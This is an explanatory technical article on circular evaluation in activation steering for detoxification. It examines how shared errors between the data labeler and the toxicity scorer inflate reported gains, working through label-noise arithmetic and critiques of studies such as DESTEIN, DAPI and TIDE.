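# Circular evaluation of steering: when one classifier both labels the training data and scores the result

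## Steering, labelers and scorers

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal activations during generation, without changing its weights. Researchers use it to make models less toxic or more truthful, or to change how readily they refuse requests. Most steering methods learn from texts labeled by whether they show the unwanted behavior. For toxicity, an automatic classifier usually rates the steered output. An evaluation is circular when the classifier that rates the output shares the errors of whatever supplied the labels. Steering can then improve the score by exploiting those errors, and no one can tell from the score alone whether the gain is real.

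A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 entries. A steering vector is a list of the same length, and steering adds it to the activations or subtracts it from them while the model generates text.

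### One detoxification run

Detoxification means getting a model to write fewer insults, threats and similar text. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, compared elaborate steering methods with the simplest one, which is a good example to follow from start to finish.

The run starts from public Jigsaw datasets of online comments that people rated for toxicity. Jigsaw is a Google unit that works on online abuse. Makarov drew 2,000 comments labeled "toxic" and 2,000 with no toxicity label of any kind, and truncated each at 128 tokens. The labeler is whatever assigns these labels. Here it is a group of people, but in other runs it is a classifier or another language model.

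Next the comments go through the model that is to be steered, and the researcher records their activations at one layer. Makarov took the layer at half depth, the 13th of 26 in Gemma and the 20th of 40 in Granite-3.1-2B, an IBM model of similar size. Averaging the activations within each class gives two points in activation space, and subtracting one from the other gives the steering vector:

v = (mean activation of non-toxic comments) − (mean activation of toxic comments)

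This is the difference of means. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, for pairs of unwanted and wanted examples, adding this vector to every unwanted example brings them closer to their wanted counterparts, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. It also beat three other vectors on their multiple-choice tests of seven behaviors. The proof takes the labels as given, though, so a vector computed from bad labels is optimal for the wrong target. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) still use the same average difference in *CausalDetox*, applying it to selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.

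During generation, each activation h at the chosen layer becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength. At α = 1, every activation moves by one difference of means. Makarov tried strengths from 0.5 to 6. Stronger steering raises the perplexity of the text, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. At strength 3, median perplexity was 33% higher than without steering on Gemma and 36% higher on Granite.

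Makarov took 3,000 sentence openings with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and had the models continue each for up to 50 tokens. The scorer, which rates the steered outputs, was toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on Jigsaw comment data. At steering strength 3, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite. The number of continuations scoring 0.5 or more fell from about 465 to 50 on Gemma and from about 615 to 128 on Granite.

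Those are large reductions, 85% and 76% of the mean score. But comments from the same source shaped both the vector and the scorer.

The overlap is more direct in *DESTEIN* (2024). Li, Jiang and colleagues had GPT2-large write 10,000 texts and used Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, to pick out the 500 most toxic. GPT-4 rewrote these in a respectful tone, and the average difference between rewrite and original became the steering vector. Perspective also scored the steered output, although the researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini compare their outputs with those of other methods as well.

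*DESTEIN* also trains a probe for each attention head and steers harder where the probe is more accurate. A probe is a linear classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the text is toxic. Other methods, including inference-time intervention, have used a probe's weights as the steering vector. A probe learns from the same labels used to compute the difference of means, so swapping one for the other doesn't correct the labeler's errors.

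### What a toxicity score means

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how certain the classifier is that the text is toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scored 0.7 is therefore no more severe than one scored 0.5. A plain "shut up, idiot" can easily score higher than a veiled threat.

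Researchers disagree about how literally to read a Perspective score as a probability. Perspective's documentation, in a passage quoted on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) accepts the probability reading because Jigsaw calibrates the scores. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jigsaw normalizes them against a set that is half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real body of text.

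The objection matters especially for steering. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in a pool where half the texts are toxic. If only 5% are toxic, and toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise look as before, then by Bayes' rule the same score means a chance of about 11%. Successful detoxification produces such a pool, so the better the steering works, the less likely a text with a given high score is to be toxic. Consistent with this, Welbl and colleagues found that human raters judged most high-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models to be non-toxic.

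To count toxic texts, researchers pick a threshold score, commonly 0.5. A harmless text above it is a false positive, and a toxic text below it is a false negative. Perspective makes both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues cite "I am a gay man", which scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests, and an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

RealToxicityPrompts turns such scores into two measures of a model. Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, drawn equally from four ranges of Perspective score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

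- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. With N prompts and s(p, i) as the score of continuation i of prompt p, it is (1/N) Σ max[s(p, 1), …, s(p, 25)], where the sum runs over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Unsteered GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts, and 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. In the *DESTEIN* experiment, steering lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203 and toxicity probability from 0.567 to 0.061. Comparisons between such figures depend on the number of continuations per prompt. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual benchmark, uses 10, and the maximum of 10 scores tends to be lower than the maximum of 25. Makarov used neither measure, only the mean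 score of one continuation per prompt.

Both measures depend on the highest score for each prompt, so they are sensitive to false positives. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the scorer wrongly flags 3% of its continuations, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations is flagged is 1 − 0.97²⁵, so the model gets a toxicity probability of about 53%. If steering then removes whatever triggers the false positives, that figure can fall to zero with no change in how toxic the model is.

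### The same error at both ends

A labeler that flags "I am a gay man" makes a systematic error, a mistake tied to a recognizable feature of the text. Here the feature is an identity term (a word that names a social group). *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, a paper from Jigsaw itself by Dixon, Li and colleagues, showed how imbalances in training data lead to biases of this kind in real classifiers.

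Harmless sentences about gay people are now in the toxic class, so the average activation of that class partly reflects the topic, and the steering vector points away from mentions of gay people as well as from insults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsteered model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 60 are abusive and 30 are harmless mentions of gay people. A scorer that makes the same error as the labeler flags all 90. If steering suppresses only the 30 harmless sentences, the measured toxicity rate falls from 9% to 6%, even though the model is exactly as abusive as before. The model has also lost some of its coverage, which is the ability to write about a given group.

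A real steering vector would presumably also remove some abuse, but we cannot tell from the score how much of a gain is false.

False negatives are harder to notice. If the labeler misses veiled hate, those texts go into the non-toxic class, so the steering vector isn't built to point away from them and may point slightly toward them. A scorer that also misses veiled hate won't detect the problem.

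The term "circular evaluation" comes from Hartmann and colleagues, who describe the pattern across toxicity research. Perspective supplied training labels for classifiers and for methods of controlling generation, and was then used to score the results, so models with Perspective's biases scored well on tests that had the same biases. Jigsaw will keep the service running only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. That will end the use of Perspective itself to label and score, but it won't affect runs like Makarov's, where the link between training and scoring is the Jigsaw comment data.

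### Why fresh prompts do not help

The standard defense against a misleading result is to test on data that played no part in building the method, and this works against overfitting. If a researcher tries many layers and strengths on the same prompts and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new prompts. Im and Li guard against this by choosing the multiplier on a validation set and reporting results on a separate test set.

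Circularity is a different fault. Write the score of a text as s = t + e, where t is the score an ideal judge would give and e is the scorer's error. Steering changes the average of each, so

change in s = change in t + change in e.

Overfitting can bias the estimate of the left-hand side, because the chosen settings may score better on the prompts used to choose them than on others. Testing on new prompts fixes this, and using more of them narrows the margin of error. But the left-hand side includes the change in e, so new prompts don't remove it. With 100,000 new prompts, the invented model above would still show its one-third improvement, with tighter error bars.

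Makarov reports both faults in the same study. Pilot runs that helped choose some of the configurations drew on the same 3,000 prompts as the final evaluation; a held-out set would have avoided this. The vectors and toxic-bert also both derive from Jigsaw comments, so steering may learn to remove exactly what toxic-bert detects. Changing the prompts would not fix this second fault. Makarov added three other scorers to address it, but acknowledges that they reduce the risk without removing it.

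Testing on held-out data can fail to reveal an error that the data shares with the training set, as happened with Perspective. Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that the classifier did well on its test set and that the Jigsaw team had audited the human labels, but users found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. In the training data, most comments with such terms were labeled toxic. Test comments from the same pool have the same imbalance, so a classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity will usually be right about test comments containing it. A difference of means computed on such comments picks up the same association even if every label is correct, so a run with careful human labelers can still be circular.

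## Tracing where the labels and the scores come from

A reader can start judging a steering study by identifying who or what labeled the data used to build the steering vector, what data the scorer was trained on, and which scores the researchers looked at when choosing the layer and steering strength. The first two facts show whether the labeler and the scorer share a source. The third matters because tuning against the scorer can produce a false gain even when they do not.

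The scorer's error can be split into two parts, e = c + u. The first, c, comes from the labels the scorer learned from, for example if raters tended to mark any mention of a group as toxic. The second, u, is specific to this classifier. When the same classifier supplies both the labels and the scores, steering can exploit both parts. A vector computed directly from human ratings that the scorer also learned from can pick up c but contains no information about u. But if the researcher then tries several layers and keeps the one with the best score, u matters again, because layers that trigger fewer of the scorer's own mistakes have an advantage.

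Suppose that 10% of an unsteered model's texts are toxic and the scorer wrongly flags another 3%. Steering at layer 10 cuts the toxic texts to 5% and leaves the false positives unchanged, so the measured rate is 8%. Steering at layer 20 cuts the toxic texts only to 6% but also removes two-thirds of the false positives, so the measured rate is 7%. A researcher who relies on the score will pick layer 20, although layer 10 reduces toxicity more.

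The three facts are rarely in one place. A paper's methods section usually names the labeler, but the scorer's training data may appear only in the scorer's own documentation, and the choice of layer and strength is often in an appendix and sometimes not public at all. *ConVAWG* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, steers toward toxicity and sets three strengths using a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, along with checks of perplexity and diversity. Details of how the layer was chosen are available only on request.

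It also helps to check how each part of a dataset was collected. In a set of toxic and non-toxic pairs, people may have written the polite half, but someone first had to find the toxic half, perhaps with a classifier. If a developer doesn't disclose a scorer's training data, the right entry is "unknown" rather than "independent". Of the three extra judges Makarov used, one was trained on offensive tweets and one on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups. The third, a commercial model called JEV, has undisclosed training data.

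### Degrees of overlap

The overlap is closest when the same classifier supplies both the labels and the scores, as Perspective API did in *DESTEIN*. TIDE, the method Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) present in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, goes further by using Perspective's scores directly instead of labeled examples. It changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. Saglam and Kalogerias regard this as a form of steering, although it does not touch the deeper layers. TIDE makes small random changes to the embeddings, has the model continue the prompt from each altered version, and gets a Perspective score for every continuation. It uses these scores to estimate which direction lowers toxicity, takes a step that way, and repeats until the score is below 0.5, after which Perspective also scores the result.

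On 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share for which at least one of GPT-2 Large's three continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 63.9% to 0.3% with TIDE. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran *DESTEIN* on these prompts, and it left 6.2%. But *DESTEIN* had the lower average maximum toxicity, at 0.116 against 0.156, so TIDE is ahead on toxicity only by the measure that uses the same threshold as its stopping rule. TIDE's text was more fluent, with a perplexity of 5.5 against 8.7. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE, unlike the other methods, has access to the scorer while it works, and they scored the outputs again with Detoxify. TIDE has nearly solved the problem of getting a low score from Perspective, but their conclusion that it has "largely resolved" detoxification through embeddings goes too far.

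The labeler and the scorer overlap more loosely when both derive from the same human ratings. Two classifiers trained on the same comments will differ in many of their individual mistakes, and one rater's slip on one comment has little effect on either. But both will learn any bias that many raters share and any imbalance in the comments. A steering vector computed directly from the ratings picks up the same biases and imbalances. Makarov's run used such a vector, and its scorer, toxic-bert, is one of the Detoxify classifiers.

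*DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) is a second example. It trains probes on 159,571 Wikipedia discussion comments, which people had rated and Jigsaw had released for a public competition, to get separate vectors for insults, obscenity, threats, identity hate and other toxicity. As GPT-2 Large generates each token, the method subtracts whichever vector best matches the current activations. The output's mean toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.415 to 0.089. Jigsaw hasn't documented its data sources well enough for outsiders to tell how many training comments the probes and Perspective share, but both sets of ratings come from Jigsaw and probably follow the same scheme.

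In work on truthfulness, the labels and the scores usually come from the same benchmark. Inference-time intervention learns its directions from the true and false reference answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual scorer, GPT-judge, is a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to judge answers to those questions. If a reference answer is wrong, the steering may learn the mistake and GPT-judge may score it as true.

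A language model can also fill both roles. In *DESTEIN*, GPT-4 wrote the respectful rewrites and later helped judge the steered outputs. If GPT-4 tends to treat bland text as respectful, its rewrites could have built that bias into the vector, and its judgments could then have favored the bland outputs. The use of Gemini, from a different developer, as the other judge gives some protection. Rewriting a text and comparing two texts are also different tasks, so GPT-4 may not make the same mistakes in both. If a language model labels and scores with the same prompt, the overlap is as close as when a single classifier does both.

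In the most independent kind of evaluation, the labels and the scores come from separate data and separate people. The human evaluation by Wang and colleagues comes closest to this. Part of their training data is ParaDetox, in which people rewrote toxic sentences in non-toxic form. For the rest, the language model Vicuna-13B wrote a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence, and each paraphrase was labeled according to the instruction Vicuna received. Two raters who did not know which method had produced which text then judged 60 outputs. They found 24.0% toxic without steering and 18.4% with it. This is a difference of only about three texts in 60, so the sample is too small to settle much.

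Labels and scores from separate sources can still share the same error. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, many of which people can interpret. They fed in a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory words, noted which features responded, and discarded the irrelevant ones after reading automatically generated descriptions. No toxicity classifier took part in this step. They scored the results with Detoxify, which, according to documentation cited by Hartmann and colleagues, rates profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. A list of swear words has the same flaw. If steering stops the model from swearing in a friendly way, Detoxify will count that as less toxicity, even though the list and the classifier have no common origin. The scale therefore ranks how closely the labels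 and scores are related, but it can't measure how much of a gain is false.

### Perspective in the research literature

Hartmann and colleagues traced Perspective's role on a much larger scale. A systematic search turned up 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen are critiques, and the authors sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline against which to compare other toxicity or hate speech detectors | 83 |
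| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse in social science | 50 |
| Filtering the data used to train language models | 29 |

The circular pattern they describe has three steps. Researchers first used Perspective's scores as training labels, both for toxicity datasets and for methods of controlling what a model generates. They then tested models trained on those labels against Perspective's output, either directly or through benchmarks that Perspective had labeled. Finally, they used Perspective to score language models that others had built with its labels. Researchers also turned the scores into yes-or-no labels using thresholds such as 0.7, which they often didn't report.

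Even the papers that tested Perspective as a detector are less reassuring than their number suggests. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually follow the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. If so, good agreement with those labels shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but does not show whether the scheme captures toxicity.

This position paper states that its account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. It does not estimate how much the loop inflated any result. Its counts also don't show how many papers used Perspective in both roles, because the four categories add up to exactly 223 and each paper appears to be assigned to only one. For example, it cites Welbl and colleagues as an example of filtering, but that study also used Perspective to evaluate the filtered models.

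One of their examples also needs correcting. They name DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, describe something different. Their method runs three language models side by side: the base model, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. Each model gives every possible next token a score (a logit), and the method combines them as

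z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where z is the base model's score, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. This changes the output probabilities and not the internal activations, so it isn't steering in the strict sense, but the labels play the same part. They came from people. The comments were from a Jigsaw competition, and the researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it so, and as non-toxic if none had. That gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments.

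Perspective was the automatic scorer, so DExperts belongs with Makarov and *DAPI* among the studies that share human labels. The researchers set α to 2.0 after looking at the trade-off between detoxification and fluency, so Perspective's scores probably influenced the choice of strength too. But they also paid crowd workers to compare outputs.

The mix-up may come from a baseline in the same paper. Following Gehman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues scored a large collection of web pages with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2%, and trained GPT-2 further on those pages. They then scored the result with Perspective, so for this baseline the same classifier did both label the training data and score the output. The baseline lowered the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.360, while DExperts lowered it to 0.128. The methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect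 of the labels, but it does show that closer overlap between the source of the labels and the scorer doesn't always bring a better score.

### Six recent studies

The same three questions apply outside ordinary text. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) worked with ProGen2, a model that writes amino-acid sequences. Here, "toxic" means that the protein is a toxin. They took their labels from a keyword in UniProt, a public protein database, and scored the generated proteins with the classifier ToxDL2. They cite the ToxDL2 paper as precedent for their choice of keyword, so the classifier probably learned from the same annotations.

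Their preferred method contrasts the outputs of two models, much as DExperts does. For each of four groups of animals, they report the strength at which ToxDL2 found the fewest toxins. At those strengths, the share of predicted toxins fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. They also tried a difference of means. Applied at every layer, it lowered the toxin rate whether they added the toxic direction or removed it, so both versions would have looked like successes going by ToxDL2 alone. But if the vector controlled toxicity, adding it should have raised the rate. Measures of protein quality also got worse, and they conclude that the steering was disrupting the sequences in general.

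| Study | Labeler | Scorer | Choice of layer and strength | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Perspective, on trial continuations | Perspective | Stops when Perspective's score is below 0.5 | Same classifier |
| Cho and colleagues | People, on Jigsaw competition data | Perspective | Layers compared by Perspective score and fluency | Same human labels |
| Makarov | People, on Jigsaw competition data | toxic-bert | Main layer fixed at half depth, several strengths reported | Same human labels |
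| Fernández Burda and colleagues | UniProt toxin keyword | ToxDL2 | Strength with the lowest ToxDL2 toxicity | Probably the same labels |
| Goyal and colleagues | List of offensive words, feature descriptions | Detoxify | Best single feature by toxicity score | Separate sources, but tuned on the scorer |
| Wang and colleagues | ParaDetox rewriters, Vicuna-13B | Detoxify, plus two raters | Detoxify score and perplexity | Separate sources, but tuned on the scorer |

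In five of the six studies, the scorer influenced the choice of settings. Makarov's is the exception, at least for the layer and strength of the difference of means. So the two studies with the most independent labels, by Goyal and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, are still exposed to Detoxify's errors. Goyal and colleagues had three to eight candidate features per layer. In the simplest version of their method, they steered with one feature at a time and reported the one that lowered toxicity most, which favors any feature that happens to suppress Detoxify's false positives.

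Wang and colleagues tried different strengths and numbers of attention heads. On Mistral-7B, steering 18 heads at strength 5 lowered the Detoxify score to 0.046 but raised perplexity from about 9 to 72, so they chose five heads, with a score of 0.248. Perplexity helps detect incoherent text that scores well, but not a model that has stopped mentioning Muslims and writes fluently about something else. The toxicity figures in the main ParaDetox results also match those in the comparison of settings, exactly for three of the four models, which suggests that the researchers chose the settings on the same data they used for the final scores.

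In *DAPI*, Cho and colleagues compared four layers and chose the last, the 36th. Perspective's mean score fell steadily with depth, from 0.356 at the first layer to 0.089 at the last. Subtracting a vector at the last layer acts almost directly on word choice, lowering the probability of the tokens closest to that vector. For the identity-hate vector, those tokens included "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which are ordinary identity terms of the kind that Perspective is known to score too high. Some of the last layer's advantage could therefore come from avoiding such words. The published tests measure toxicity, fluency and variety of wording, so they would not reveal that loss of coverage.

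### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw stopped handling requests for Perspective access and larger quotas in February 2026, and it is offering no direct help with moving to another service. Once Perspective closes at the end of December, nobody will be able to repeat an evaluation that used it or score a new method's outputs with it.

Repeating an older study exactly was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which a later version changed about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. Saglam and Kalogerias rescored all their baselines for this reason. Anyone tracing an older study should therefore note when the labels and the scores were each obtained. If they were obtained a year apart, they may have come from somewhat different versions of the classifier.

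Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve a record of them. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. A researcher can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective. The archive has no scores for newly steered outputs, because Perspective never scored them. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues say they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them.

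The obvious replacement for Perspective is Detoxify, which is open and widely used. Three of the six studies in the table use it or toxic-bert as their main scorer. But Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so a researcher who builds a steering vector from Jigsaw comments and switches from Perspective to Detoxify still has a scorer derived from the same human labels. Guard models such as Llama Guard are language models built to detect harmful content. Their definition of harm comes from a prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as toxic, and the prompt and model version belong in the record too.

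## How a labeler's errors enter the steering vector

A labeler's errors can change a steering vector in two ways. Random errors shorten the vector but don't change its direction, so a higher steering strength compensates for them. Errors that correlate with a feature of the text, such as the mention of a group, turn the vector toward that feature, and changing the strength doesn't correct this. If the scorer makes the same errors, the change in direction looks like an improvement.

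### Random errors shorten the vector

The arithmetic is easier to follow if the vector points toward toxicity, so that steering subtracts it. Let μ_T be the average activation of truly toxic texts, and μ_N the average for texts that are not toxic. Let p be the share of truly toxic texts among those labeled toxic, and q the share among those labeled non-toxic.

Errors are random within each true class if the labeler is equally likely to miss every toxic text and equally likely to flag every harmless one. The toxic texts under either label are then a fair sample of all toxic texts, and the same goes for the harmless ones. So

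mean of texts labeled toxic = p μ_T + (1 − p) μ_N

mean of texts labeled non-toxic = q μ_T + (1 − q) μ_N

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

v = (p − q)(μ_T − μ_N).

This is the true difference of means multiplied by p − q. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes label noise with the same two mixtures and assumes that the two shares of wrong labels, 1 − p and q, add up to less than 1. This assumption keeps p − q positive; otherwise the vector would be zero or point in the opposite direction.

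Both shares are conditional on the label, like the noise rates in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), so they depend on how common toxicity is. For example, a labeler might miss 10% of toxic texts and flag 10% of harmless ones. If half the pool is toxic, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, and the vector keeps 80% of its length. If only a tenth of the pool is toxic, half of the flagged texts are harmless, and the vector keeps about 49%. Drawing equal numbers from the two labeled classes afterwards does not change these percentages.

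If the classes are equal in size and every label has the same probability σ of being flipped, the errors multiply the vector's length by 1 − 2σ. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) derives this factor for a classifier that compares each item with the class averages, and shows that the flips don't change the classifier's decisions as long as σ is below one half. The length does matter in steering, but it is easy to correct by raising the steering strength. A vector at 80% of its clean length, used at strength 1.25, shifts activations exactly as far as the clean vector at strength 1.

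The formula holds for averages over an unlimited number of texts. In a finite sample, the vector also contains sampling noise, which does not shrink when the signal does. This noise falls with the square root of the number of texts, so a vector shrunk to half its length needs about four times as many texts for its direction to be equally precise.

Vectors taken from a probe's weights have no such guarantee. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) reports a test on a known counterexample, three points in a plane. With 20% of the training labels flipped, the classifier based on class averages still made no errors, while a linear support vector machine with almost no regularization (a penalty on large weights) misclassified 21% of test items on average. Logistic regression, the usual form of a probe, can fail in the same way. Strong regularization brings either method close to the class-average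 solution, so anyone using a probe's weights should report how strongly they regularized it.

### Errors that follow a feature turn the vector

The formula assumes that the harmless texts in the toxic class are a representative sample of all harmless texts. That assumption fails when the labeler flags harmless sentences for naming a group, because too many of the mislabeled texts then mention one. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) focuses on random noise and leaves aside this kind of noise, which depends on the features of the text.

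A simple model shows what happens instead. Suppose that toxicity adds a vector t to a text's activation, that mentioning a group adds a vector g, and that everything else averages out to the same value in both labeled classes. Then

v = (p − q) t + (r − s) g,

where r is the share of texts labeled toxic that mention a group, and s is the share of texts labeled non-toxic that do.

Let t, the direction for toxicity, and g, the direction for mentioning a group, be perpendicular and of length 1. Of the texts labeled toxic, 80% are truly toxic and 50% mention a group. Of the texts labeled non-toxic, 10% are truly toxic and 10% mention a group. The steering vector is then (0.8 − 0.1, 0.5 − 0.1) = (0.7, 0.4), which is about 30 degrees away from t.

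Now let the scorer have the same weights, 0.7 for toxicity and 0.4 for group mention. Subtracting the vector once lowers the score by

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65.

About a quarter of this gain comes from mentioning groups less. If the scorer gave toxicity the same weight but ignored groups, the score would fall by 0.49. Doubling the steering strength doubles both the gain from less toxicity and the false gain from fewer mentions of groups, so the false share remains about a quarter.

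The group coefficient appears in both the vector and the scorer, so its contribution to the gain is squared. If the coefficient were 0.1 instead of 0.4, it would account for only 2% of the gain, while at 0.7 it would account for half. Systematic errors therefore do little harm here unless they are large.

The example scores activations directly, while real scorers read text. The false gain therefore appears only if the shift leads the model to write about groups less, and evaluators have to measure whether it does. The example also assumes that the directions for toxicity and for mentioning groups are perpendicular, which may not be true in a real model. If they overlap, even a vector for pure toxicity will push the model away from mentioning groups.

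### Labeler error or real correlation

As with the Jigsaw comments, a real correlation between toxicity and group mentions can produce the group component even with perfect labels. Two different collections of text can give the same vector, (0.7, 0.4). For example, each label could have 1,000 texts, divided as before.

In the first collection, the class labeled toxic contains 200 harmless texts, all of which mention a group, and 800 toxic texts, 300 of which do. In the class labeled non-toxic, 100 texts mention a group, and all of them are harmless. By true class, 33% of toxic texts and 27% of harmless texts mention a group, so group mentions are only weakly correlated with toxicity. In the second collection, the labeler's errors are random, but 61% of toxic texts mention a group and only 4% of harmless texts do.

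| | Mostly labeler error | Real correlation, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts that mention a group | 33% | 61% |
| Harmless texts that mention a group | 27% | 4% |
| Vector from the actual labels | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4) |
| Vector from perfect labels | (1, 0.06) | (1, 0.57) |

Relabeling the first collection by hand would nearly remove the problem. Relabeling the second would only lengthen the vector, without changing its direction. A researcher can't tell from the vector which situation they are in, so people have to judge a sample of the training texts, including texts with and without group mentions.

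A steering vector can pick up a feature that correlates with the label even when every label is correct. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for image generation, computed from correctly labeled prompts such as "young woman" and "old man". Steering with this vector changes the person's gender along with their age. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as other features that a difference of means can pick up, and warns that hidden imbalances can remain even in data that researchers have deliberately balanced.

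In an extreme case, the unwanted feature accounts for almost all of the steering vector. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. The researchers computed a vector from answers labeled as right or wrong. Those labels were correct, but they also separated entailments from contradictions almost perfectly.

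Steering with this vector on the contradictions alone raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. When Yuan and Vlachos applied it to 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of them. On three other benchmarks, raising the model's score for the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering, so the vector mostly encoded which answer to give.

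The size of the collapse is less certain than the diagnosis. Yuan and Vlachos chose a strength of 1.5 from a range of values and write that no strength repairs contradictions without damaging entailments. But they also report perfect accuracy on the whole source benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, which contradicts that claim and suggests that some of the damage may come from steering too strongly at 1.5.

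### What matched pairs remove

Matched pairs can remove the group component, whether it comes from error or from correlation. Each pair has a toxic text and a non-toxic text that are otherwise alike, including in whether they mention a group. If c is everything the two texts share, then

toxic text = c + t + noise

non-toxic text = c + noise

and the difference is t plus noise, which averages out over many pairs. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, use a model of this kind for detoxification, with a further term for very common words.

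The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two class averages, so subtracting within pairs adds nothing by itself. Pairs help because they make both classes mention groups equally often, which makes r − s zero. A researcher could get the same result by balancing the two classes on group mention without pairing the texts, but pairing balances every shared feature, including ones nobody thought to list.

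Pairs also protect against many systematic errors. If the labeler swaps the two texts in a pair, the pair contributes −t instead of t, and c still cancels. If it swaps a fifth of all pairs, and all the swapped pairs are about gay people, the vector shrinks to 0.6t but gains no component for mentioning gay people. The protection is weaker if homophobic abuse has its own direction within toxicity, because the swapped pairs then push the vector toward that kind of abuse.

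How well this works depends on how closely the pairs match. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a language model supplied 100 subjects for each concept, and a template turned them into pairs that differ in one word, like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Toxic comments rarely have such a close harmless counterpart, so researchers usually have a person or a language model rewrite them. Suppose half of the toxic texts mention a group, and the polite version drops the mention in two out of five of those. Then r is 0.5 and s is 0.3, so the vector regains a group component of 0.2. GPT-4's respectful rewrites for *DESTEIN* carry this risk. Counting identity terms on both sides of the pairs before computing the vector is a quick way to check for it.

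Uppaal and colleagues found signs that their paired texts still differed somewhat in topic. They identified the main directions in which the pair differences varied in GPT-2 and listed the words closest to each. The first two directions matched profanity and insults, but the next two matched words such as "disclaimer", "nation" and "globalization".

Even exact balance doesn't guarantee that steering will work equally well on every input. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports experiments on multiple-choice questions where the desired answer was equally often A and B in the training data. Steering still worked better for one letter than the other, and which letter depended on the dataset. Balancing a feature removes it from the average difference, but the model may still respond differently to inputs that have it.

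### Experiments with corrupted steering data

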